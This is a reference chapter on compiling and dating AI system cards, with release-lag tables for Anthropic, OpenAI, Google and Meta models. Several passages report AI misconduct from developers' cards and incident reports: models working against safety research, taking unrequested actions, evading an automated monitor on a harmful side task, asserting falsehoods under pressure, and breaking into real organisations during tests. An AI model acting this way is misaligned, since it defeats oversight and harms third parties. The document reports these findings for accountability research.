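The July 2026 edition of *Model System Cards* (2026), published by Ask Sage, a company that supplies access to other firms' AI models, lists 18 OpenAI models. Ten have a card of their own, a shared card, an update or an addendum. Five smaller models, including GPT-5 Mini, rely on a parent model's card, and the three GPT-4.1 models have only a launch post. OpenAI's coverage is therefore 15 of 18 models if parent cards count and 10 if they do not. Ask Sage considers the parent card the correct document for a smaller variant. By contrast, Arab48 reports that SemiAnalysis did not extend a flagship's results to other sizes or versions.

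Each approach is right about some risks. If the largest model in a family cannot help someone make a weapon, a smaller one trained the same way probably cannot either. But the smaller model may have more everyday faults, such as inventing facts or giving in to people trying to get around its safeguards. A workable rule is that a card covers every model it names as a subject, but not an older model mentioned only for comparison. The compiler also notes whether the card gives separate results for each model covered. Under this rule, the answer for OpenAI's 18 models depends on how many of the parent cards name the smaller variants.

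The AI Accountability Lab faced the same problem with training summaries. Google issued one document for a broad "Gemini Pro" family, while Anthropic and Mistral published separate ones that often showed important differences between models in the same family. OpenAI had published a summary for GPT-5.6 Luna but not for GPT-5.6 Sol. The group accepted that OpenAI might not have to publish a second summary if Sol was built on Luna, but it plans to treat such models separately in future. Its count of 20 missing summaries depends partly on such judgements.

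The tested version of a model may differ from the one released under the same name. OpenAI launched GPT-4o on 13 May 2024, but its outside testers worked on various snapshots of the model from early March until late June, according to *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by the newsletter writer miclchen. The compiler should record whatever the developer discloses about the version behind each result.

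### Dating a card

The date on a system card's cover may be the day the developer finished writing it rather than the day it was published. Other evidence can confirm or correct the date.

1. Developer announcements and change logs often give the day of publication.
2. The creation date stored in a PDF file normally gives the earliest day the developer could have posted that file. If the developer has since replaced the file, the date belongs to the replacement.
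3. Web archives, such as the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine, store dated copies of pages. The last copy without the card and the first copy with it mark the period in which the card appeared on that page.
4. Hugging Face keeps a history of changes to each model's files, including its card. The site's "CreatedAt" field dates the model's page, so it cannot show when the developer added the safety results.

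Suppose an archived copy of Alder's model page from 20 March has no card, a copy from 23 March has one, and the PDF's creation date is 21 March. A cover date of 22 March is consistent with this evidence. If the cover instead said 1 March, the compiler should reject that date and record that the card was published between 21 and 23 March, which gives a publication lag of 20 to 22 days.

For a revised card, publication lag ends with the first version that meets the test for a qualifying document. Otherwise, a developer could post an empty page at launch, fill it in a month later, and be recorded as having published on time. Later additions, including the developer's account of a failure, are dated to the revision that introduced them. Many revisions change nothing important. For example, ConductAtlas' *Document monitoring timeline* (2026) records a change to OpenAI's GPT-5.5 card, detected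 on 20 August 2026, that only replaced links to related announcements. Automated monitoring can detect a change, but someone still has to compare the two versions to judge whether it matters.

Some cards describe a model that is not generally available, such as Anthropic's April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview. A comparison should list each such card in its own row, labeled "limited access", and give totals with and without these rows. Leaving the card out would deny the developer credit for publishing something it could have kept private, but counting it without comment could make the developer look more open to the public than it is.

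The compiler should settle all these rules before looking at the results and date any later changes. Epoch AI's *Changelog* dates such changes for its database. The entry for 2 May 2025, for example, records that Epoch had clarified which models it labels as frontier models.

### A coding sheet

The sheet below has one row for each piece of information, with entries for two of Alder's models as of the 30 June cut-off date.

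| Field | What to enter | Alder's largest model | Alder's smallest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name | Developer, family and exact model name | Alder Large | Alder Small |
| Access dates | Limited access, public preview, general availability, weights | Preview 1 March, general availability 1 June | Preview 1 March, general availability 1 June |
| Release | First day open to anyone beyond the developer and its invited testers | 1 March | 1 March |
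| Document | Type and location of the first qualifying document | System card, Alder's website | None |
| Match | Own results, named only, or not named | Own results | Not named |
| Tested version | Version behind the results, if the developer discloses it | Preview version | None |
| Card date | Day or period, with the evidence | 22 March, from the cover, PDF and archived copies | None |
| Revisions | Date and substance of each | None | None |
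| Publication lag | Days from release, or "no card" with the model's age | 21 days | No card after 121 days |
| Search | Places searched and cut-off date | Alder's website, Hugging Face, web archive, 30 June | Alder's website, Hugging Face, web archive, 30 June |

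## Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic and OpenAI usually publish a system card on the day they release a model. Since early 2025, Anthropic has done so for every main language model whose card's exact publication date can be determined from public information. OpenAI has been less consistent. It published one card 23 days after release, wrote none for the GPT-4.1 models, and released Pro versions of GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 without publishing safety results for them.

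### The release record

The two tables below cover the companies' main language models and one research tool. They leave out image and voice models and most small variants, so they cannot be used to calculate a coverage rate. As in the previous section, the lag is measured from the day customers can use a model for their own work. "Not exact" means that the lag cannot be determined to the day from public dates. The last column gives a card's length where a reader has counted it.

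| Anthropic model | Release | Card | Lag in days | Document |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 24 February 2025 | 24 February 2025 | 0 | System card, just over 40 pages |
| Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 | 22 May 2025 | 22 May 2025 | 0 | Shared system card, 120 pages |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 5 August 2025 | 5 August 2025 | 0 | Addendum to the Claude 4 card |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 September 2025 | 29 September 2025 | 0 | System card |
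| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15 October 2025 | 15 October 2025 | 0 | System card |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 November 2025 | 24 November 2025 | 0 | System card |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 February 2026 | 5 February 2026 | 0 | System card |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 17 February 2026 | 17 February 2026 | 0 | System card |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Limited access only | 7 April 2026 | Not exact | System card, 244 pages |
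| Claude Opus 4.7 | April 2026 | Day not recorded | Not exact | System card |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | May 2026 | Day not recorded | Not exact | System card |
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | 9 June 2026 | 9 June 2026 | 0 | Shared system card, 319 pages |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 30 June 2026 | 30 June 2026 | 0 | System card |
| Claude Opus 5 | 24 July 2026 | 24 July 2026 | 0 | System card |
| Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | 1 September 2026 | 1 September 2026 | 0 | Shared system card, over 200 pages |
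| Claude Opus 5.5 | 22 September 2026 | By 2 October 2026 | 10 at most | System card |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | September 2026 | By 2 October 2026 | Not exact | System card |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | October 2026 | October 2026 | Not exact | System card |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 | 9 November 2026 | November 2026 | Not exact | Shared system card |

Anthropic has published a document for every main model from this period. Its developer site lists a card for each one from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4.6, and a later copy of the list adds Opus 4.7. The list also shows that Anthropic covered an earlier upgrade, Claude 3.5 from 2024, in an addendum to the Claude 3 model card. Opus 4.1 also has only an addendum, although Anthropic files it under "system card".

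Some of the cards with inexact dates could still have been published shortly after release. Anthropic released Opus 5.5 on 22 September, according to Reuters. Anthropic (2026) linked to the card in a report dated 2 October on its Transparency Hub, a site that summarises its safety work. The card therefore appeared within ten days of release. Given Anthropic's usual practice, it probably appeared on release day, but an archived copy of the launch page would be better evidence.

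| OpenAI model | Release | Card | Lag in days | Document |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep research | 2 February 2025 | 25 February 2025 | 23 | System card |
| GPT-4.5 | 27 February 2025 | 27 February 2025 | 0 | System card |
| GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-4.1 nano | 14 April 2025 | None | No card | Launch post only |
| o3 and o4-mini | 16 April 2025 | 16 April 2025 | 0 | Shared system card |
| o3-pro | 10 June 2025 | None of its own | No card | Reference to the o3 card |
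| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 7 August 2025 | 0 | System card, with biology tests of the Pro version |
| GPT-5.1 | 12 November 2025 | 12 November 2025 | 0 | Addendum to the GPT-5 card |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 11 December 2025 | 11 December 2025 | 0 | Update to the GPT-5 card |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 11 December 2025 | None | No card | None |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 5 February 2026 | 5 February 2026 | 0 | System card |
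| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 5 March 2026 | 5 March 2026 | 0 | System card |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 5 March 2026 | None | No card | None |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | Day not recorded | Not exact | System card, with some coverage of the Pro version |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna | 26 June 2026, limited preview | 26 June 2026 | 0 | Preview card, then a full card on 9 July |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September 2026 | 3 September 2026 | 0 | System card, about 28,000 words |
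| GPT-6 Sol and Luna | 22 September 2026 | 22 September 2026 | 0 | Appendix to the Astra card |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 29 September 2026 | Not found | Unknown | See below |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 26 October 2026 | October 2026 | Not exact | Addendum to the Astra card |
| GPT-6 Cyber | 5 November 2026, limited access | November 2026 | Not exact | System card |
| GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol | 17 November 2026 | 17 November 2026 | 0 | Shared system card |

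Anthropic's system cards are much longer than OpenAI's. In May 2025 the programmer Simon Willison noted that the Claude 4 card ran to 120 pages, nearly three times as many as the card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Thirteen months later, the card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 ran to 319 pages, by the count in Bike4Mind's *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5*. Free Systems' *Model Cards* puts OpenAI's Astra card at 28,000 words, or about 70 pages at 400 words a page. Zvi Mowshowitz called OpenAI's GPT-5.6 preview card a light read by his standards because it lacked much of what Anthropic includes. Length is only a rough guide to what a reader learns, though, since many of Anthropic's pages cover tests of ordinary ability.

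### Anthropic's card for a model it did not release

Anthropic published the 244-page card for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, although only selected organisations could use the model. According to *Overview*, a reader's online guide to the card, this was Anthropic's first card for a model that was not generally available commercially. It was also the first to apply version 3.0 of the Responsible Scaling Policy, which was rewritten in February 2026.

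Anthropic described Mythos Preview as its best-aligned model to date, meaning the one that most reliably behaved as its developers intended. The model's rate of destructive actions in Anthropic's test was 0.8%, down from 25% two generations earlier. Anthropic also said the model posed more alignment-related risk than any before it. Both can be true, because a model that misbehaves less often can still do more damage when it does, if it is more capable and people trust it with more access.

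Anthropic published a document of that length for a model most people could not buy, though neither the voluntary promises of 2023 and 2024 nor its commercial interest clearly required it. The card gave outsiders two months to study a Mythos model before Fable 5 reached the public in June. OpenAI disclosed less when it held back GPT-6.1 Astra that September. Its public explanation, as Bloomberg quoted it, was a single sentence that described the kind of failure that had worried OpenAI, but not how often it occurred or under what test. A comparison of publicly released models only would miss both disclosures.

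### The criticism of the Fable 5 and Mythos 5 card

The most detailed outside criticism of an Anthropic card comes from the Centre for AI Security and Safety (CAISS) at Simula, a Norwegian research institute. Michael Riegler and five colleagues compared the card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google. They assessed the reporting but did not test the models. Simula summarises their findings in *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

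The US government had issued an emergency export-control directive that barred foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using the two models. Anthropic responded by shutting them down for everyone, so nobody outside the company could test them at the time. The system card was most of the public evidence about them during that period. By 24 July, the Opus 5 card described Fable 5 as Anthropic's most capable general-access model.

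CAISS found that outsiders could not reproduce several of the strongest benchmark results. Some depended on Anthropic's internal testing software or on private evaluations, and others needed very large computing budgets or settings that the public interface does not offer. CAISS found the same practices at OpenAI and Google, and credited Anthropic with saying more than either about how its models compare with rivals. It also rated Anthropic ahead of its competitors on contamination, which occurs when test questions leak into a model's training data and inflate its score. However, it criticised Anthropic for no longer disclosing some details about contamination that it used to give.

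The group's harshest judgement concerns safety regressions, meaning tests on which the new model did worse than the old one. It named three:

- In tests by the UK AI Security Institute, Mythos 5 was about seven times more likely than older versions to compromise safety research, which CAISS explains as actively working against attempts to test the model.
- Mythos 5 and its safeguards were less effective at blocking prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads.
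- The model handled conversations about self-harm less well.

CAISS accepts that Anthropic reported all three, but complains that it did so "quietly beneath a reassuring headline". CAISS calls this the clearest sign that the card presents the model as better than the evidence shows.

The card's executive summary only partly supports the complaint. Anthropic wrote there that Mythos 5 performed "broadly comparably" to Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview in resisting malicious attacks, with scores between the two on coding and computer-use safety. Someone who read only the summary might not realise that the model had become easier to attack than Mythos Preview. However, the summary openly reports "some regressions" on self-harm and room for improvement on child safety. Anthropic said that it had largely dealt with these problems by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions it gives the model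 on claude.ai. This change would not reach other companies that build on the model with their own instructions, so the regression mattered more to them than the summary suggests.

The sevenfold figure is harder to assess because Simula's article gives no starting rate, and seven times a very rare behaviour may still be rare. The figure does show why a developer should report such a result prominently, since a reader who sees only the new rate cannot tell that the trend has reversed.

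CAISS also objected to a safeguard that lowers the model's performance on advanced tasks without explicitly telling users. Simula's article does not say which tasks trigger it or how much performance falls. It may be different from another safeguard in the same card, which sends flagged questions about biology and cybersecurity to an Opus model instead. Users who encounter the hidden safeguard may mistake a poor answer for the limit of the model's ability, and outside researchers may publish scores that are too low for the same reason. Since CAISS worked from the documentation, Anthropic evidently disclosed the safeguard in the 319-page card but not in what users see as they work.

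Simula's article includes no reply from Anthropic. Anthropic worded regressions differently in the next card in the series, for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. In the executive summary, it called Mythos 5.1 "a slight regression" from Opus 5 on overall misaligned behaviour, though an improvement on Mythos 5. It added that the model accepted unverifiable claims of authorisation somewhat more readily than Opus 5. It is not known whether CAISS influenced that wording.

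CAISS also found regressions like Anthropic's in OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5 and concluded that the weaknesses in reporting were industry-wide.

### Deep research and GPT-4.1

OpenAI released its deep research tool to subscribers on its most expensive plan on 2 February 2025 and published the system card on 25 February, the day it extended the tool to cheaper plans. The table counts the card as late, although it was on time for the cheaper plans, because paying customers had already used the tool for their own work for 23 days without a card. Nolan and Kahn also counted it as late.

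OpenAI never published a system card for GPT-4.1, which it released to developers in three sizes on 14 April 2025. It said it would not write a separate card because GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model". This reasoning fits the narrower reading of the White House commitments. It is also somewhat persuasive for catastrophic risks, since OpenAI released the stronger o3 two days later with a card that covered them.

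OpenAI's reasoning that only a frontier model needs a system card is much weaker for everyday failures. GPT-4.1 was for software developers, who needed to know how often it ignored instructions or invented facts. Its rank against the best model had little bearing on that. OpenAI later published fuller information on cheaper models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna, so it seems to have moved away from this view.

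### The Pro models

Parv Mahajan and a co-author discovered by accident that GPT-5.2 Pro had no system card, as they describe in *The current SOTA model was released without safety evals* (2026; "SOTA" means state of the art). They were evaluating Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model, and wanted a score for GPT-5.2 Thinking on LAB-Bench, a set of biology research questions. Claude Opus 4.6, which they were using to run the tests, tested GPT-5.2 Pro instead and spent $6,000 of their computing budget.

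Researchers who tested GPT-5.2 Pro without tools found that it scored 78.3% on Fig-QA, the LAB-Bench section on scientific figures. This was higher than they expected and comparable to Opus 4.6's score with tools. They looked for OpenAI's own result to compare with theirs but found no safety-relevant score for the Pro version. OpenAI had released it on 11 December 2025, and Opus 4.6, the first model that seemed to them to outperform it, came out 56 days later. Their best guess was that for about two months, the strongest model for biology work that could be used for good or harm had no published safety tests.

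The same thing happened on 5 March 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Thinking with a system card and GPT-5.4 Pro without one. Mahajan and a co-author compared the scores that three companies had published on five capability benchmarks, but did not test GPT-5.4 Pro themselves. GPT-5.4 Pro beat Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and Anthropic's Opus 4.6 on four of the five, by margins of 0.1 points on graduate-level science questions to 6.2 points on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract puzzles. They inferred from this that it probably also led on tests of dangerous virology knowledge. The inference is reasonable but untested, and they noted that the companies had not all given their models the same tools.

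Mahajan and the co-author thought it very unlikely that GPT-5.4 Pro posed a catastrophic risk, mainly because OpenAI's automated filters for dangerous requests also protect the Pro version. They found no public sign that OpenAI had tested the Pro version for safety, and they said they would bet a significant sum that any internal testing was less thorough than the testing of GPT-5.4 Thinking. This is their opinion, and OpenAI may have unpublished results.

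The post was edited after commenters corrected it on two points. The gap was older than GPT-5.2, since OpenAI had released o3-pro without its own card in June 2025 and others had complained at the time. A Pro version is also probably not a separate model. It seems to run the Thinking model several times in parallel and select the best answer, using extra software around the model (scaffolding).

When OpenAI released o3-pro, it referred readers to the o3 card because both used the same underlying model. The likely reasoning, as one commenter explained it, is that safety checks on a model should establish that it is safe to deploy with any software wrapped around it, including software written by an attacker. If they do, OpenAI's own wrapper adds no safety concern. The commenter added that OpenAI had not said this explicitly about later Pro models, though its documentation implied it.

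The argument depends on how many attempts testers gave the underlying model at each dangerous task. If they kept the best of many attempts, their results already include most of what a Pro version can do, but if they allowed only one, they may have underestimated the Pro version. OpenAI acknowledged in the GPT-5 card that parallel computing could raise scores on some tests and that GPT-5 Thinking was near the High threshold in biology, so it also ran its biology tests on the Pro version. OpenAI has since treated its leading models as High in biology anyway, so a higher Pro score arguably would not have changed the safeguards. Outsiders would still need the score to judge how quickly dangerous abilities are improving.

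Anthropic also reasons from one model to another, but it goes from the stronger model to the weaker one, which is less risky than OpenAI's reasoning from weaker to stronger. It decided that Sonnet 5.5 was below its higher thresholds for weapons and autonomy partly because the more capable Opus 5.5 was below them. This inference is safe as long as Opus 5.5 is more capable, and readers can check that because Anthropic also published separate results for Sonnet 5.5. On Anthropic's index of overall capability, for example, Sonnet 5.5 scored 167.93 and Opus 5.5 scored 169.12.

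Under this reference's rules, GPT-5.2 Pro and GPT-5.4 Pro each get a row marked "no card". OpenAI sells them under their own names and prices and lists them as separate models in its API, unlike a setting that makes one model think longer. A compiler who disagrees can delete the rows, which leaves GPT-4.1 and a late card as OpenAI's only gaps. California's law does not settle whether they count as separate models, since it requires a new report only for a new or substantially modified model.

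OpenAI's more recent practice is closer to what the critics wanted. 4o4 AI, a website that summarises AI documents, reports that the GPT-5.5 card describes how OpenAI evaluated GPT-5.5 Pro. An outsider could estimate the gap without OpenAI's help. The commenter suggested asking the Thinking model the same question many times, having a model pick the best answer, and comparing the result with a single attempt.

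As a more permanent solution, Mahajan and the co-author proposed that one to three people at an existing organisation keep a set of published tests ready to run on any major model released without a substantial card. The first tests would cover biology, virology, cybersecurity and misbehaviour. They expected cost to be the main obstacle. They also blamed outsiders, including themselves, for reading too few cards in full and noticing the missing ones so late.

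### From GPT-5.6 to GPT-6.2

OpenAI published a system card for its next family, GPT-5.6, before most people could use the models. At the US government's request, it first offered them only to a small group of partners whose participation it had disclosed to the government. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) came out on 26 June, the day the preview began, and the company promised an updated version for general release. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) followed on 9 July.

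OpenAI disclosed in the early card that, in tests of programming work, GPT-5.6 was more likely than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what the user intended, including by taking actions nobody had asked for, although the rates were low. OpenAI also estimated how the model would behave in ordinary use by having GPT-5.6 Sol rewrite the last reply in each of a set of past ChatGPT conversations and counting the replies that broke the company's rules. Disallowed sexual content rose from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies, while disallowed mental-health responses fell from 0.03% to 0.02%. Outsiders cannot repeat this test because they do not have the conversations.

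OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September with a card the same day, and it has revised the card several times since. On 9 September it rewrote parts of the alignment section to say which tests it had built after training the model, and added that an absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable in every setting. It also removed a chart comparing how often models reason about being graded, to reduce confusion. On 22 September, 19 days after release, it corrected Astra's scores on HealthBench, a test of medical answers, because it had set up the original runs incorrectly.

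The Astra card now also covers other products. On 22 September OpenAI added an appendix on GPT-6 Sol and Luna, which it released that day. *Introducing GPT-6 Sol and Luna* says they were trained with methods similar to Astra's, so a shared document makes sense. A week later OpenAI added an appendix on dots, always-on agents that run on Astra. Anyone searching for a title containing "Sol" or "dots" could wrongly record that no card covered them.

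It is unclear whether OpenAI published a system card or addendum for GPT-6.1 Sol, which it announced on 29 September as offering nearly Astra's intelligence at a fifth of the standard price. The Astra card's change log records the dots appendix on that date but has no entry for GPT-6.1 Sol. The newest documents on OpenAI's deployment safety site include an October update for GPT-6 Sol and Luna and the addendum for GPT-6.1 Terra, but nothing for GPT-6.1 Sol. OpenAI may have posted a separate addendum in September that has since moved down the list, so "not found" is the fair entry until somebody searches the older documents. If no addendum exists, the gap would be more serious than for the Pro versions, because OpenAI presented GPT-6.1 Sol as a new model with a different level of ability.

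OpenAI also published a card for GPT-6 Cyber, a model that finds and exploits security flaws. It released the model to a few vetted customers on 5 November, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*. OpenAI used it to help develop working exploits for 948 vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system. The company gave GPT-6 Cyber a cybersecurity rating of Critical, up from High for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Cyber. Like Anthropic's card for Mythos Preview, this card covers a model the public cannot use, and a comparison should credit both companies on the same terms.

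Anthropic and OpenAI have both published system cards for their newest models. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, according to its *Announcements*, and OpenAI released its GPT-6.2 models on 17 November. Goel reports Anthropic's claim that the model behind Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 matched or outperformed recent versions on most alignment measures (*Anthropic launches Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 with faster AI capabilities*).

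### What the companies publish outside their cards

A system card describes a model at launch, and both companies publish other documents that cover later findings or many models at once. Anthropic's main one is a periodic risk report. The August 2026 edition introduced the higher estimate of misalignment risk that later appeared in the September card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1.

Anthropic's Transparency Hub condenses each card into a few pages. The entries for its smaller models show that they need their own results, because readers could not have predicted those results from a larger model's card. Sonnet 5.5 misled users less often than Sonnet 5 on seven of eight kinds of behaviour, across about 4,100 simulated sessions. But it gave slightly more wrong answers to factual questions, and under pressure it was more willing to say things it believed to be false. Anthropic also tested whether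 Opus 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 could carry out a harmful side task without an automated monitor noticing. On one test, when the monitor could not see the models' reasoning, Opus 5.5 succeeded 49% of the time and Haiku 5.5 only 6%, partly because Haiku often declined to try.

OpenAI opened a safety evaluations hub in 2025. Engadget's *OpenAI promises greater transparency on model hallucinations and harmful content* describes it as a page of results on false statements, harmful content, instruction-following and attempts to get around safeguards. OpenAI planned to keep the page up to date. Under this reference's rules, a result there that names a model would count as a qualifying document, and the lag would run to the day the result appeared. OpenAI may therefore have published safety results for models listed as "no card", such as GPT-4.1.

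OpenAI also announces some risk decisions before it publishes the system card. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, dated 1 September, disclosed that Astra had met the company's Critical threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI released the model and its card two days later. In a submission to the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, a voluntary reporting scheme, OpenAI wrote that it includes outside testers' findings in its cards "where possible and relevant", which leaves the company to decide which findings to include.

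Developers disclose some of their most serious failures in incident reports. On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face disclosed an attack on its systems. Four days later OpenAI found that its agents had probably carried out the attack during a test, and in August it published the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. According to Anadolu Agency, Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests dating back to April. Anthropic had published the Mythos 5 card 51 days earlier. Anyone who read only system cards would have learned of these break-ins late, if at all. Which company disclosed first depends partly on whether the Hugging Face incident is dated from the victim's report of the attack or from OpenAI's report that its models were responsible.

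These scattered documents are hard to track. ConductAtlas recorded a change to an OpenAI safety page that removed links to several system cards and technical reports and added a "Load more" button below the list. The documents may still exist at their old addresses, but a reader who checks only the visible list would think OpenAI had published less than it has.

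## Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI each released a leading model between March and July 2025 with a short card or none, and all three have published more since. Google now usually publishes a card on release day. Meta has moved from a short card to a long safety report, but the public dates of its 2026 documents are too vague to calculate the exact lag between release and publication. xAI, which renamed itself SpaceXAI in July 2026, went from no card to one of about 40 pages in 13 months, but in 2026 it published at least two cards late.

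### Google's releases

Google keeps one public list of its cards, Google DeepMind's *Model cards*. Its more than fifty entries cover image, music and robotics models as well as Gemini, the model family behind Google's chatbot. Each entry has a single date, in a column headed "Published or updated date", so a revision replaces the original date. A card cannot have first appeared after its listed date, so one dated on the model's release day was available at launch. If the date is later, it shows only the longest the delay could have been.

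| Google model | Release | Card | Lag in days | Document |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | February 2025, experimental | None | No card | None |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March 2025, preview | By 17 April 2025 | 23 at most | Model card, six pages, then a longer report in late June |
| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | 1 August 2025 | 1 August 2025 | 0 | Model card |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18 November 2025 | 18 November 2025 | 0 | Model card |
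| Gemini 3 Flash | 17 December 2025 | 17 December 2025 | 0 | Model card |
| Gemini 3 Deep Think, updated version | February 2026 | None of its own | No card | Reference to the Gemini 3 Pro evaluations |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 19 February 2026 | 19 February 2026 | 0 | Model card |
| Gemini 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Flash | May to August 2026 | By 19 May, 21 July and 13 August 2026 | Not exact | A model card each |
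| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 2 September 2026 | 2 September 2026 | 0 | Model card |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 30 September 2026, restricted access | By 13 October 2026 | 13 at most | Model card |

### The Gemini 2.5 Pro case

Google released a public preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without a card. On 2 April it told Fortune that it had tested the model before releasing it and that a report was coming. As Nolan and Kahn noted, Google did not say whether it had given the model to the British or American government testing institutes, although it had given earlier Gemini models to the British one.

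Google published a model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro about three weeks after releasing the model. The card was six pages long, according to *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* (Kahn and Nolan, 2025). Google said it would publish a detailed technical report when it made the final version of the 2.5 Pro "model family" fully available, and would do so "once per model family". It called any suggestion that it had broken its commitments "inaccurate".

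Both reasons depend on labels that Google chooses. Google had called the model a preview, but people could already use it through two Google products, and Google was offering it widely to American college students. Google seems to have applied the same reasoning to the previous generation. Gemini 2.0 Pro has no card, and Google notes in a footnote to its list of cards that the model came out only as an experimental model. If an experimental or preview label postpones the safety report, a developer can have millions of users before it is expected to publish any test results.

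Kevin Bankston, who advises on AI governance at the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, called the six pages "meager". He said they lacked results from adversarial testing, such as attempts to get instructions for a biological weapon. He suggested that Google might have released the model before finishing its safety tests, or finished them and adopted a policy of withholding the results until every Google user had the model. Google's statement of 2 April contradicts the first explanation, at least for the tests it had planned. The second fits what Google said about the final version, but Google did not confirm it.

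Bankston also worried that the phrase "once per model family" might mean Google would stop publishing separate results for versions it had tuned for purposes such as programming or cybersecurity. Tuning can change a model's behaviour markedly, so results for the base model may not apply to the tuned one.

The longer report came in late June 2025, about three months after the public began using the model. Google's list now dates the 2.5 Pro card to 27 June, which implies a lag of 94 days, but the first version appeared after about three weeks. Most of the detail came two months after that first version, so neither date alone gives the full publication history.

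### The lawmakers' letter

Sixty British lawmakers accused Google DeepMind in August 2025 of violating the commitments it had made at the Seoul summit. PauseAI, a group that campaigns to halt the development of the most powerful AI, published their open letter, and *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* (Nolan, 2025) reported its contents on 29 August. The signatories objected that the card was late, that it was "minimal" and lacked substantive detail on outside evaluations, and that Google had refused to confirm whether the UK AI Security Institute had taken part in testing.

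They asked Google for three things:

- to define deployment as the point when the public can use a model,
- to publish safety evaluations on a set timetable for every future release, and
- to name the government agencies and other outsiders who tested each model, with exact dates.

The first request would have removed the main excuse for the delay, since a preview that anyone can use would count as deployed.

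Google replied that it stood by its testing and reporting and was keeping its public commitments, including the ones from Seoul. It added that Gemini 2.5, like its other models, had undergone rigorous checks, "including by U.K. AISI and other third-party testers". This answered the question it had avoided in April, but the statement, as Nolan quotes it, did not give the date or results of the institute's tests. The lawmakers presumably asked for dates because a test in June would not have helped someone who started using the preview in March.

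The Seoul text sets no deadline for a model's report, so the lawmakers' complaint about the delay relied more on the text's purpose than on its wording. Their complaint about outside testers has firmer support, because signatories agreed to explain what role, if any, outsiders play.

### Google's cards since Gemini 3

Google published the card for Gemini 3 Pro on the day it released the model, although it called the model a preview, a label it had previously treated as a reason to wait. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) states that it contains more essential information than earlier cards, namely details of the training data, the model's distribution and its intended uses. These details help developers who build on Gemini, but none of them is a safety result, so the card's greater length does not by itself answer Bankston's criticism.

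Google has also published cards for many smaller models. Its list has separate entries for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, its cheapest models, and for versions that produce images or speech. OpenAI, by comparison, uses a larger model's card for several of its small models. Bankston's fear about variants has therefore mostly not come true, with two possible exceptions.

The first is Deep Think, the slower reasoning mode. Google gave the Gemini 2.5 version its own card in August 2025, but the list has no entry for the Gemini 3 version or its February 2026 update. Google said the tests of Gemini 3 Pro applied. The second is Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber, which Google launched alongside 3.8 Flash, according to iClarified. The list has an entry only for 3.8 Flash. That card may cover both models, in which case only the title is missing, but cybersecurity was one of the two kinds of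 tuning Bankston had given as examples.

Google's list dates the card for Gemini 3.5 Flash to 19 May 2026. Gemini 3.5 Pro has no card, but Google shelved that model, according to United Daily News, so it needed none. In July 2026 someone remarked that Gemini 3.5 had no report comparable to those of its rivals. The remark was wrong if it meant that there was no card, but it could be right about depth. Google sometimes publishes a longer report apart from the card, as it did for Gemini 2.5 Pro, so checking the claim requires looking for both documents and comparing their contents with a rival's.

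Google announced Gemini 4 Argon, its newest flagship, on 30 September 2026 and at first gave access to a limited group, 9to5Google reported. The card is dated 13 October. Google may have published it on the first day and revised it later, or first published it when it was ready to offer the model more widely. An archived copy of the list from early October would show which happened. The difference matters legally because California's deadline is the day the first customers can use a model for their own work.

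### Meta

Meta's card for Llama 4 was about as long and detailed as Google's six-page card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to Kahn and Nolan, and AI safety experts criticised it for the same reasons. But Meta published its card sooner after release than Google did. It released two Llama 4 models on 5 April 2025, and Nolan and Kahn were already reporting criticism of the card on 9 April.

| Meta model | Release | Card | Lag in days | Document |
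|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Scout and Maverick | 5 April 2025, open weights | By 9 April 2025 | 4 at most | Shared model card, about as long as Google's six pages |
| Muse Spark | 8 April 2026 | 2026 | Not exact | Long safety report |
| Muse Glimmer | 10 August 2026, open weights | August 2026 | Not exact | Card listed by Free Systems |
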